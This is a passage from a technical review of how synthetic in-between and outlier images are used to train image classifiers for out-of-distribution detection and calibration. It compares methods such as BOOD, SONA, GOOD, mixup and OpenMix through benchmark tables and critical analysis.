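4. It pushes these across the boundary in the same way, then takes two more steps.
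5. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from each result. Liao and colleagues made 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in all.
6. A new classifier trains on the labelled photographs and the pictures, with an energy-based loss that separates the two.

The update in steps 2 and 4 is z ← z + α sign(∇_z loss(z, y)), with α = 0.015. This is a standard adversarial attack applied to features instead of pixels. Addepalli and colleagues also followed a classifier's gradients to make their fish-hen, but they changed the pixels directly, while BOOD uses a generator trained on photographs to turn the changed features into an image.

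Liao and colleagues justify this design by citing the success of POEM, which selects outliers near an estimated boundary. But POEM's boundary separates known images from outliers, whereas BOOD crosses the boundary between two known classes, so a point just across the boundary from hen to fish may be a fish rather than an outlier. Whether BOOD's images are good negatives therefore has to be tested, and its ablations on CIFAR-100 provide some evidence.

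| Features used to draw the negatives | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a class boundary, unchanged | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Randomly chosen, pushed across | 44.3 | 89.8 |
| Moved away from the class centres | 40.5 | 91.6 |
| Random noise added | 19.0 | 95.0 |
| Closest to a class boundary, pushed across (BOOD) | 10.7 | 97.4 |

In the first row, the generator presumably produces negatives that are still recognisable examples of known classes, and training then treats them as outliers. The resulting detector ranked a known image below an unknown one in 92% of pairs.

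Randomly chosen features pushed across the class boundary did slightly worse than Dream-OOD, which had an FPR95 of 40.3%, so crossing the boundary is not enough by itself to do better. Adding random noise to features, instead of pushing them towards another class, did much better. Liao and colleagues do not say which features they added noise to. If they used the features closest to a boundary, starting near the boundary accounts for about 21 of the 30 points by which BOOD beat Dream-OOD, and the push towards another class for only about 8.

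Liao and colleagues also varied the number of extra steps from 0 to 5 and found that two worked best. They suggest that fewer steps may leave the features too close to the known data, while more may move them into another class. Their sample images do gradually turn into other classes as the steps increase. The best number depends on the step size and probably on how far apart the classes are, so two is unlikely to be right for every dataset. They acknowledge that such settings are hard to tune and that the classifier may be wrong about whether an unfamiliar feature has crossed the boundary.

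### What the averages hide

The table shows the main comparison from Liao and colleagues, with average FPR95 and accuracy on the known classes, both in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 80.2 | 79.0 | 48.1 | 87.6 |
| Boundary-seeking GAN | 87.4 | 70.1 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| VOS | 74.0 | 78.6 | 49.0 | 87.5 |
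| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 87.5 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 78.0 | 35.4 | 87.9 |

BOOD beat Dream-OOD by 29.6 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 3.4 on ImageNet-100, where it did slightly worse on SUN, one of the four test sets. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about one percentage point. Liao and colleagues tuned at least five settings and describe no separate set of outliers for tuning, which may have inflated the CIFAR-100 result.

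The test sets are also mostly far-OOD. Those for CIFAR-100 consist of house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. On two near-OOD tests for ImageNet-100, reported in an appendix, BOOD's average FPR95 was 64.9%, against 67.2% for Dream-OOD. BOOD still accepted almost two thirds of the unknown images as known, and the appendix gives no figure for an ordinary classifier.

The GAN row is doubtful. It represents the method of Lee and colleagues, whose experiments showed better detection than an untreated classifier in every comparison. Here the method does worse than using no negatives, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by nine points, which suggests a failed or badly tuned training run. The ImageNet-100 figures for the older methods exactly match those in the Dream-OOD paper, and later papers repeat them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

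The untreated baseline matters even more. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 48.3% for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained without outliers, on nearly the same test sets. Both papers report 40.3% for Dream-OOD, so its negatives lower FPR95 by 8 points according to *GOOD* and by 40 according to the other paper.

### Too close and too far

Several recent methods try to control how far the negatives lie from the known data. *Bad-OOD* starts with a diffusion model that generates embeddings without labels or text. It then trains a classifier to tell known data from synthetic outliers, and calibrates it so that its confidence can measure how unusual each outlier is. Outliers with intermediate scores were the most useful. Those too close to the known data risked overlapping with it, those too far away looked unrealistic, and both made detection worse.

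Gao and colleagues object to changing the embedding at all, because a small change may have no visible effect or may produce an unrelated picture. Their method, GOOD, steers the denoising instead. At each step, it calculates how changing the picture would affect either the classifier's energy or the distance between the picture's features and those of the training photographs, then shifts the picture to increase that quantity. For "hen", this produces birds with distorted combs, feathers and claws. The energy version does almost the opposite of the 2020 fusion procedure, since it lowers the overall level of the logits while fusion raises the logits of two classes.

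Gao and colleagues mix pictures made with 25 combinations of step sizes instead of searching for one ideal distance. On ImageNet-100, this lowered average FPR95 from 48.7% for the untreated energy score to 30.8%. Their headline figure of 17.7% also depends on a new detection score, which combines energy with feature distance. The score weights the two by comparing distances across the whole test set with those of known images, so it can't be computed for one image alone. The 30.8% figure is therefore the fairer one to compare with BOOD's 35.4%.

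Outliers can also be at the right distance from a class but on the wrong side of it, facing away from the other classes. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) create outliers as features rather than images. They find directions in which the features of a class hardly vary, then move outwards from the class centre along one of them. They stop in a thin shell where a point is more unusual than 95% to 99% of held-out known images. In their plots, VOS outliers surround a class and partly fill the gaps between classes, while theirs gather on the outer sides of neighbouring classes. They chose this placement to tighten the outer boundary without disturbing the boundary between classes.

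They tested this on four kinds of near-OOD data: digits in unfamiliar colours, defective industrial objects, unfamiliar dog breeds and eye diseases outside the known categories. Average AUROC was 84.6% without outliers, 85.8% with Dream-OOD, 86.2% with VOS and 93.5% with their method. On the dogs, Dream-OOD lowered AUROC from 88.4% to 79.0%, while both feature-based methods exceeded 99%. These figures need some caution because plain confidence scored only 56% on the dogs, strangely far below the 88.4% that energy scored without outlier training.

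Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, add a condition on what the picture should show. They score a feature z by

E(z) = −ε log [ (1/n) Σ_i exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε) ]

where z_1 to z_n are the training features, d is a distance and ε controls the smoothing. A high score means that few training images lie nearby. The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, and with squared distances it ranks points in the same order as an ordinary smoothed density estimate. Their method adds noise to features with high scores and keeps a candidate only if it is sufficiently isolated and still points roughly towards its own class name. Without the second condition, only 38% of the candidates stayed with the intended class, compared with 82% when it applied.

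Stable Diffusion then turns the remaining candidates into images. Sun and Liu's method had an average FPR95 of 15.3% on ImageNet-100 and 12.4% on CIFAR-100. BOOD's published CIFAR-100 result is lower, at 10.7%, but Sun and Liu left BOOD out of their ranking because it has no official public code. BOOD pushes features into another class, which Sun and Liu's method tries to prevent. Since the two methods still reach similar results on CIFAR-100, crossing a class boundary is probably not what makes these negatives useful.

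### Keeping the background and changing the object

A near-OOD photograph often shares its setting with the known classes. A detector that has learned to associate grassland with known animals is little help with an unknown animal on the same grass. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits real training photographs. Its method, SONA, adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, for example of a barn, and then removes the noise guided by two prompts, "barn" and "airliner".

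To locate the barn, SONA compares the diffusion model's noise estimates with and without the word "barn". They differ most where the barn is and least in parts that have little to do with it. SONA pushes the first region away from "barn" and towards "airliner", and steers the second back towards the original. The classifier learns a uniform target for the edited picture, and an additional loss reduces the information that the edited picture's features share with those of the original photograph.

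The table gives AUROC in percent for classifiers trained on ImageNet-200.

| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives, confidence | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| No negatives, energy | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Real outliers (OE) | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| Edited photographs, same guidance everywhere | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

Dream-OOD again improved detection of far-OOD images but did worse than an untreated classifier on near-OOD ones. SONA improved detection of both without reducing accuracy. A version of SONA that applied the same guidance across the whole image had almost no effect on near-OOD detection, so the benefit comes from treating the object and its surroundings differently. The instruction to preserve the surroundings made the largest difference, raising near-OOD AUROC from 84.6% to 88.4%.

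SONA's pictures put an unknown object in a known setting, so they are not in-between images like the fish-hen. The results suggest that useful negatives differ from known images mainly in the feature that defines the class. A fish-hen changes that feature, but the fusion procedure does nothing to preserve a natural background.

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which also starts with a real photograph. A language model that can process images lists everything in the picture except the main subject, such as the bamboo, tourists and railing around a panda. A diffusion model prompted with this list then repaints the photograph until the background elements replace the panda. After each of three rounds, SynOOD uses an ordinary classifier's energy score to adjust the starting noise and move the result towards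 the outer boundary.

SynOOD uses the pictures to fine-tune CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. CLIP then measures whether an image is closer to the known class names or to a large set of other words. On ImageNet, SynOOD raised AUROC by 2.8 points and lowered FPR95 by 11.1 points compared with earlier methods. Because CLIP has already learned much about the other words, the gain may not carry over to a classifier trained only on its own classes.

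### Finding the regions between classes

The closest recent relative of the original proposal does without a large generator. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, use optimal transport to decide which training images to combine. An autoencoder first turns each training image into a code y_i. The method then divides a space of random noise into cells, one for each image. A noise point z belongs to the image with the largest value of

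⟨y_i, z⟩ + h_i

The method adjusts the offsets h_i until every cell contains an equal share of the noise. When z crosses from one cell to the next, the image it maps to changes abruptly. Tang and colleagues keep the 10% of cell walls where the codes on either side differ most in direction, average each pair of codes in varying proportions and decode the result. No step uses class labels, so both images in a pair may come from the same class, though the large angle between their codes presumably makes this less common.

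The decoded pictures tend to show blurred features of more than one class. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still gave them an average confidence of 91%, so in-between images don't always receive low confidence. The high confidence makes these images more useful for training.

Training on these negatives lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on images of house numbers from 84% to 13%, close to the minimum of 10%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10, average confidence fell only from 86% to 65%, and 63% of the photographs were still accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images (FPR95). For a CIFAR-100 classifier, training on the negatives raised average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs from 56% to 62%. Like other methods, this one helps little with unknown images that closely resemble the training data.

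A comparison of ways to choose the pairs supports using transport. Averaging codes without the boundary selection, or averaging pixels, left the classifier considerably more confident on unknown images. Choosing cell walls at random also worked less well than choosing those with the largest angles. The choice of images to combine evidently matters, at least for confidence on these test sets.

Tang and colleagues write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy, but in their results the error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet. The increase may have come from blended pictures that still showed a known class, or from the high share of blends, which made up half of every training batch. On ImageNet, FPR95 improved by 0.4 to 3.6 points on four test sets and worsened slightly on textures.

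### The same picture with a class label

*GeNIe* (Koohpayegani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes similar pictures for the opposite purpose. It adds noise to a photograph of one class, then removes the noise using a prompt for another class. For example, it can turn a motorcycle into a cat in the motorcycle's surroundings. GeNIe then adds the picture to the training set with the label "cat". Koohpayegani and colleagues call the picture a hard negative, meaning a negative for "motorcycle" only. It is a positive example of "cat", so the classifier should be confident about it.

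The amount of noise determines the result. With too little, the picture still shows a motorcycle and the label "cat" is wrong. With too much, nothing of the original photograph remains. As the noise increases, the picture doesn't change gradually but switches abruptly from one class to the other. GeNIe finds the switch by measuring how far the picture's features have moved along the line from source to target:

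d = (Z_r − Z_S)·(Z_T − Z_S) / ‖Z_T − Z_S‖

Z_S denotes the features of the source photograph, Z_T those of an example of the target class, and Z_r those of the picture made with noise level r. The method tries several noise levels, finds the largest jump in d and keeps the picture just after it. Koohpayegani and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier augmentation methods when some or all classes have few training examples.

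Koohpayegani and colleagues suggest that the switch is abrupt because halfway pictures lie far from natural images, which makes them hard for a diffusion model to generate. If so, a point on the class boundary in BOOD's feature space will often produce a normal picture of one class or the other. BOOD would then train the classifier to reject a picture that GeNIe would train it to recognise. Wahd's method specifies a mixture more directly by giving a diffusion model two class labels. None of these papers compares the two treatments by training one classifier with class labels and another with outlier targets on the same pictures.

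### What the generator already knows

Du and colleagues say Dream-OOD requires only the known images and their class names. This leaves out the 5 billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, which certainly include animals, plants and scenes like those in the test sets. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's output learns indirectly from those pictures. It is therefore somewhat unfair to compare Dream-OOD with methods that have only the labelled images, and it may also be unfair to compare it with outlier exposure on a modest set of real photographs.

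SONA offers the best evidence that outside data isn't the whole explanation, because its results depended much more on how the generator was steered than on which unknown objects it drew. Its uniform and region-specific versions use the same generator, but only the region-specific version improved near-OOD detection by more than half a point over the untreated energy score. SONA also brings in outside information by taking its prompts from the 800 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-200, but prompts from the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion gave a near-OOD AUROC of 87.3%, only about one point lower.

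The texture results on ImageNet-100, however, suggest that the gains depend partly on the generator's training, not only on the geometry of the classes. FPR95 on textures was 54.0% for Dream-OOD and 51.9% for BOOD, but only 12.9% for a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary classifier trained without negatives. Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness to Stable Diffusion's training, which left it poor at generating unfamiliar images with texture-like features. Liao and colleagues likewise expect BOOD to do worse when the known images differ greatly from what the generator has learned, as medical scans might.

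A direct test would use real photographs from the generator's training data as outliers, in the same number and with the same loss as the synthetic images. If the photographs worked equally well, the sampling procedure would mainly be a way of retrieving outside data. None of the diffusion papers discussed here reports such a test.

### Traces of synthesis

Like the classifiers trained on small synthetic hybrids, these detectors may have learned to spot the generator's flaws. In most of the experiments, every labelled image is a photograph and every negative is synthetic, so a detector could separate the two groups by these flaws alone. Detecting such flaws would not help it recognize that a real photograph shows an unknown animal.

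Two of the CIFAR-100 test sets suggest that something other than content influences the detectors. iSUN and Places365 both consist of photographs of scenes and are about equally difficult for an ordinary classifier. For the detectors trained on diffusion images, the two sets differ in difficulty, as the FPR95 values (in percent) show.

| Method | iSUN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 76.0 | 81.7 |
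| Dream-OOD | 1.1 | 70.9 |
| BOOD | 0.2 | 40.6 |
| GOOD, 128-pixel generator | 0.1 | 54.9 |
| Sun and Liu | 0.1 | 47.5 |

A detector that had learned to recognise scenes should reject both sets. One possible explanation is resizing, since Stable Diffusion's images must be shrunk from 512 to 32 pixels for a CIFAR classifier and the iSUN images may carry similar traces. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 512-pixel generator with a 128-pixel one, FPR95 fell from 19.4% to 6.7% on house numbers but rose from 23.5% to 29.8% on textures. They attribute the overall improvement partly to losing less information in the resizing.

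But traces of synthesis can't explain everything. When BOOD generated its negatives from unchanged features of known images, the detector ranked known photographs below unknown ones in 92% of pairs. A detector that relied only on traces of synthesis would have treated all real photographs alike, and the figure would have been close to 50%. BOOD's detector must have learned something about what the known classes look like and wrongly associated it with outliers.

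SONA reduces the problem by keeping much of the original photograph's appearance, but the whole image still passes through the diffusion model's encoder and decoder. A stronger safeguard would be to have the same generator redraw photographs of known classes using their own class names. These images would keep their labels while the outliers received a uniform target, so signs of synthesis would no longer distinguish the two groups. ATOL does something similar on small images with its stand-in known classes, and Du and colleagues show that Dream-OOD can also produce extra images of known classes, which they use to improve classification.

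## Measurements of calibration

Addepalli and colleagues suggested three uses for their fused images, including improving a classifier's confidence predictions. Detection tests measure only part of this improvement, because they depend on how the images rank and not on the confidence values themselves. Training on negatives can correct a classifier's confidence on unknown images but make it worse on known ones, and a single ECE figure may not show both changes.

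### Known and unknown images in the same test

Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every known image and gets 90% of them right. For an equal number of unknown images, it assigns a confidence of 0.8 and is always wrong. Training on negatives then lowers its confidence to 0.8 on the known images and 0.1 on the unknown ones, without changing any prediction.

| Test images | ECE before | ECE after |
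|---|---|---|
| Known only | 0 | 0.10 |
| Unknown only | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Training increased the calibration error on known images but greatly reduced it on the mixed test. Whether it improves calibration in a real system depends on how often the system receives unknown images. If they make up a share q of the inputs, the ECE is 0.8q before training and 0.10 afterwards, so training reduces the error only if more than one input in eight is unknown, a share that a half-and-half test set far exceeds.

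Temperature scaling may easily repair the harm to known images. It divides all the logits by a number T, which the developer chooses after training so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out labelled images. In the example, T = 0.82 raises the confidence on known images from 0.8 back to 0.9, if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. Confidence on the unknown images stays at 0.1, because their logits are all equal and dividing them by T keeps them equal. The ECE returns to 0 on known images and falls to 0.05 on the mixed set. Temperature scaling alone would not have helped the original classifier, which was already calibrated on known images and would have kept T = 1.

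A low ECE on a mixed test set doesn't mean that the classifier can tell known images from unknown ones. A classifier that is right on 45% of the mixed set and gives every image a confidence of 0.45 has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is useless for detecting unknown images.

### Outlier exposure and synthetic negatives

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how outlier exposure affects calibration. They fine-tuned copies of ordinary classifiers with outliers, then used held-out known images to choose a temperature for each original and each copy. The test sets contained equal numbers of known and unknown images, and every prediction on an unknown image counted as a mistake. Outlier exposure reduced the calibration error even though both versions had tuned temperatures, which suggests that it improves calibration in a way temperature scaling can't. But the test doesn't separate the effect on known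 images from the effect on unknown ones, and few real systems receive unknown images half the time.

Some evidence suggests that outlier exposure can worsen calibration on images from known classes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, tracked the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct predictions during training and found that outlier exposure lowered it considerably. They describe these predictions as underconfident but report no ECE, so it is unclear how large the calibration error is or how much of it a new temperature would remove.

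Papers on synthetic negatives report ECE even less often, including those from 2025 and 2026. The main comparisons for BOOD, GOOD and SONA use detection scores and accuracy, and *Bad-OOD* uses its calibration step only to select outliers.

The confidence figures from Tang and colleagues can partly fill this gap. A classifier is wrong about every unknown image, so its ECE on a test set of unknown images equals its average confidence. After training on their transport-based blends, confidence on house numbers fell sharply, and ECE therefore fell by the same amount, but the CIFAR-100 classifier's ECE on CIFAR-10 photographs rose. The corresponding figures for known images would show whether the blends also made the classifiers underconfident.

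### Mixup

There is much more evidence on in-between images with mixed labels. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati et al., 2019) reports the calibration of networks trained with mixup on several sets of small images and on ImageNet. Mixup draws the proportions of each blend from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α = 1, all proportions are equally likely, and the image with the larger share makes up 75% of the blend on average. When α = 0.4, the average is 84%, because many blends are almost entirely one image.

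The table gives their results for a ResNet-18. It includes label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability (here 0.1) to the other classes without changing the images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.12 | 0.023 | 78.28 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.16 | 0.019 | 79.57 | 0.035 |
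| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04 | 0.100 | 79.54 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.51 | 0.089 | 79.08 | 0.066 |

(The milder mixup used α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.)

The milder mixup improved calibration slightly, while the stronger one made it about four times worse on CIFAR-10, with almost the same accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that the stronger version made the network underconfident. In their wider tests, overconfidence kept falling as α increased, but ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, so choosing α by overconfidence alone would lead to too much mixing.

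The gain on CIFAR-10 is only 0.004, the variation between runs isn't reported, and the milder rows show the best-performing value of α. The wider tests are stronger evidence for mixup, which usually had a lower ECE than ordinary training and the other ways of softening labels. On ImageNet, mixup was better calibrated than label smoothing with a large ResNeXt-101 network but not with a ResNet-50. The mixup networks' ECE also stayed low when Thulasidasan and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs instead of the usual 200.

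To test whether the blended images or their labels improved calibration, the researchers blended pairs of images as before but gave each blend the full label of the image that contributed more. For example, they labeled a blend of 60% fish and 40% hen "fish". The calibration benefit disappeared, which they took as evidence that training with hard labels contributes to overconfidence.

This control shows that mixed images alone aren't enough, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of soft labels. It trains the network to be fully confident on images that are nearly half something else, which may itself have caused some overconfidence. Label smoothing is the opposite control, with soft labels and unmixed images. It improved calibration in most of the wider tests but worsened it on both datasets with the ResNet-18, whose ordinary version was already fairly well calibrated. Soft labels can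 correct overconfidence, but they easily overcorrect a network that isn't very overconfident.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also connect underconfidence with manifold intrusion, in which a blend coincides with a real image that has a different label. In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023) looked for such collisions by measuring the distance from each blend's features to those of the nearest real image of any class not in the blend. They found average distances between 0.45 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100 for five kinds of mixup, and suggest that blends mostly fall into the empty space between classes. However, the measure leaves out the two classes in the blend, so it would miss a half-and-half blend that still looked like a real image of one of them. It's also hard to judge whether 0.46 is large without the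 distance between ordinary images of different classes for comparison.

Manifold mixup, a variant that blends a network's internal features instead of its input images, did not reliably improve calibration. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.22 for manifold mixup and 0.047 for ordinary mixup with the same ResNet-18 architecture. After 2,000 epochs, manifold mixup's ECE had fallen to 0.06.

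### The cheaper alternative

Temperature scaling fits a single number on held-out labelled images, which takes a few minutes of computing. It never changes which class has the largest logit, so it can't reduce accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues left it out of their main ECE comparison, reasoning that it is applied after training and generally produces well-calibrated scores. Their results therefore show that mixup can improve on an uncorrected network, which is easier than improving on a network with a tuned temperature.

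A method can have a lower ECE than another before temperature scaling but a higher one after it. Suppose half of the test images are easy, with 99% of predictions right, and half are hard, with 70% right. An ordinary two-class network gives them confidences of 0.9999 and 0.845, for an ECE of 0.077. Its logits are twice as large as they should be, so dividing them by a temperature of T = 2 reduces the ECE to zero. A second network, trained to be less confident, gives the two groups confidences of 0.95 and 0.75. Its ECE is only 0.045, but it is underconfident on the easy images and overconfident on the hard ones. Changing the temperature moves both confidences in the same direction, so even the best temperature only lowers the ECE to 0.042.

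*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) found that networks trained with mixup were usually harder to calibrate after training than those trained ordinarily, and attributes this to the way mixup penalises confidence. Temperature scaling is the better starting point for a developer who only wants reliable confidence on known classes, and mixup needs some other justification, such as its higher accuracy.

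Temperature scaling is less suitable for unknown inputs, because the developer chooses T without using such inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then used the network's confidence to detect ImageNet photographs of other classes and Gaussian noise. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Method | Unknown photographs | Gaussian noise |
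|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.3 | 95.9 |

The drop for temperature scaling is surprisingly large. Changing T can alter the order of the confidences when there are ten classes, though not when there are two, because the result also depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Even so, one wouldn't expect the detector to become almost useless. ODIN, a detector that combines a high temperature with small changes to the input, did better than plain confidence when Zhu and colleagues tested it with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 35.0% against 51.7%. The poor result on STL-10 may be due more to that particular temperature or implementation than to temperature scaling in general.

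For a more informative test of confidence far from the data, they altered STL-10 images by increasing amounts in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence fell and then rose again, even though its accuracy was approaching that of guessing. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, much as its accuracy did. Mixup blends always lie between training images, so this improvement extended beyond the region the blends cover.

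### When mixing makes noise look familiar

Mixup's success on noise didn't carry over to another experiment. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area. If a patch of hen covers 30% of a fish photograph, the label is 0.7 fish and 0.3 hen. Each part of the picture stays sharp, so it looks less like a double exposure than a mixup image. The researchers trained a PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 with each method and used confidence to detect unknown images. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of their seven test sets.

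| Unknown images | Ordinary | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, resized | 84.2 | 56.8 | 91.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 86.5 | 76.3 | 90.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 86.4 | 59.0 | 93.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.7 | 23.4 | 99.7 |
| Uniform noise | 89.2 | 0.8 | 99.8 |

An AUROC of 0.8% means the mixup network was more confident on uniform noise than on nearly every real photograph. Mixup lowered the AUROC by 67 points here, whereas on STL-10 it had raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise by almost 23 points.

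The strength of the mixing may explain part of the conflict. Yun and colleagues tried mixup with α = 0.5 and α = 1, while the STL-10 network used α = 0.4. Strong mixing makes a network underconfident on known images, and if its confidence on unknown images falls by less, the two groups become harder to separate. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixup made outputs more spread out on both known and unknown images, which blurred the difference between them. They therefore keep the ordinary loss on unmixed photographs and add mixup as an extra term. The Yun and STL-10 experiments also differ in network, number of classes and image size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of mixing strength.

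Results on noise are also less reliable than one would expect from the number of test images. The ordinary network's AUROC on uniform noise was 89.2%, yet it rejected none of the noise at the threshold that accepts 95% of known photographs. Every noise image therefore scored above the lowest 5% of photographs but, on average, below 89% of them, so the noise scores must have been bunched closely together just above the threshold. A network responds to different fields of random pixels in much the same way, so the whole test set behaves almost like a single image. The AUROC can come out near 0% or near 100% depending on where the cluster of scores falls, which could easily change from one training run to the next.

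The photographs are better evidence, and on these CutMix beat ordinary training in all five sets that Yun and colleagues used. But the advantage may not extend to harder tests. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation* (Jeong, Cha and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Yun, tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes that classifiers tend to label with high confidence. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score the proportion of test images that come from outside those classes.

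The network trained without mixing did best, with 16.96%, followed by mixup with 16.30% and CutMix with 15.85%. Blending three or more images instead of two raised the scores to 16.87% and 16.73%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that all the mixing methods are highly overconfident on such images. But if the test contained the usual one unknown image for every five known ones, guessing would give 16.7%. In that case, none of the networks could usefully detect these images, and their ranking hardly matters.

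### Detecting the classifier's own mistakes

Calibration on known images also does not measure whether a classifier's confidence is lower when its prediction is wrong. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a prediction is correct or wrong. Misclassification detection measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It uses the same scores as OOD detection, with correct predictions in place of known images and wrong predictions in place of unknown ones. FPR95 is then the share of wrong predictions accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones.

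Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure makes this worse. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 300,000 web photographs as outliers after removing those that showed a CIFAR class. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, for a WideResNet, including results with their own method, OpenMix. The figures for unknown images are averages over six test sets.

| Training | Mistakes accepted, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes accepted, CIFAR-100 | Unknown images accepted, CIFAR-10 | Unknown images accepted, CIFAR-100 |
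|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 56.6 | 40.8 | 77.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8 | 63.0 | 3.5 | 49.0 |
| OpenMix | 22.1 | 55.0 | 16.9 | 68.9 |

Outlier exposure rejected unknown images far better than the other methods but was the worst at flagging mistakes. It also raised the FPR95 for mistakes with the other two networks on both datasets.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the network's features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes, and found that outlier exposure reduced this ratio. Packing each class more tightly leaves room around it for unknown images. But a misclassified image is a known image that lies near the wrong class, and if that class is very compact, the image may end up among the correctly classified ones. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove that tight packing caused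 the loss.

OpenMix changes both the outliers and their target:

1. It blends each outlier pixel by pixel with a labelled image, in proportions that are mostly between 30:70 and 70:30.
2. It divides the label in the same proportions between the labelled image's class and a reject class. A blend of 60% horse and 40% building gets 0.6 for "horse" and 0.4 for "reject".
3. The network trains on these blends and on ordinary, unmixed photographs. For CIFAR, both losses have equal weight.
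4. At test time, the largest known-class probability serves as the confidence.

OpenMix's blends, like those in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, lie between a known class and an outlier, but OpenMix also uses a reject class. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one variant, they kept the blends but spread the reject class's share of the label evenly over the known classes. With ten classes, the horse–building blend then gets 0.64 for "horse" and 0.04 for each of the other nine.

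| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 for mistakes | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 for mistakes | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 95.9 | 56.6 | 80.8 |
| Unblended outliers, reject class | 30.1 | 95.6 | 60.2 | 78.7 |
| Blends, uniform share | 49.7 | 95.8 | 64.7 | 80.1 |
| Blends, reject class (OpenMix) | 22.1 | 97.2 | 55.0 | 82.6 |

The blends and the reject class helped only in combination. This is one of the few experiments that change the target while keeping the negatives the same, and the effect on CIFAR-10 was nearly 28 points. A plausible reason is that the uniform share puts some probability on every wrong class, so the network learns to be less confident in "horse" whenever a horse is faint. With a reject class, that probability goes to the reject class instead.

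The comparison with mixup is more relevant to the fish-hen, since mixup blends known classes. Zhu and colleagues tested mixup on the same three networks and two datasets. In all six cases, confidence separated correct predictions from mistakes slightly less well than after ordinary training, as measured by AUROC. RegMixup had a lower AUROC than ordinary training in five of the six cases, and OpenMix had a higher one in all six. However, many of the differences on CIFAR-100 are under a percentage point. Networks trained with mixup or RegMixup also made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

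A second measure averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all possible thresholds. On that measure, RegMixup beat ordinary training in all six cases, while plain mixup did so in only two. OpenMix was the best of the three methods in every case.

RegMixup and OpenMix both keep training on unmixed photographs, and both mix much more strongly than is usual for mixup (α = 10). In OpenMix, strong blends worked better than weak ones. Raising α from 0.1 to 10 lowered the FPR95 of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 46.7% to 39.6% and raised its accuracy from 92.8% to 95.0%. Strong mixing harmed calibration in ordinary mixup, which replaces the clean photographs with blends. It may therefore be safer to add in-between images to the training data than to replace the clean photographs with them.

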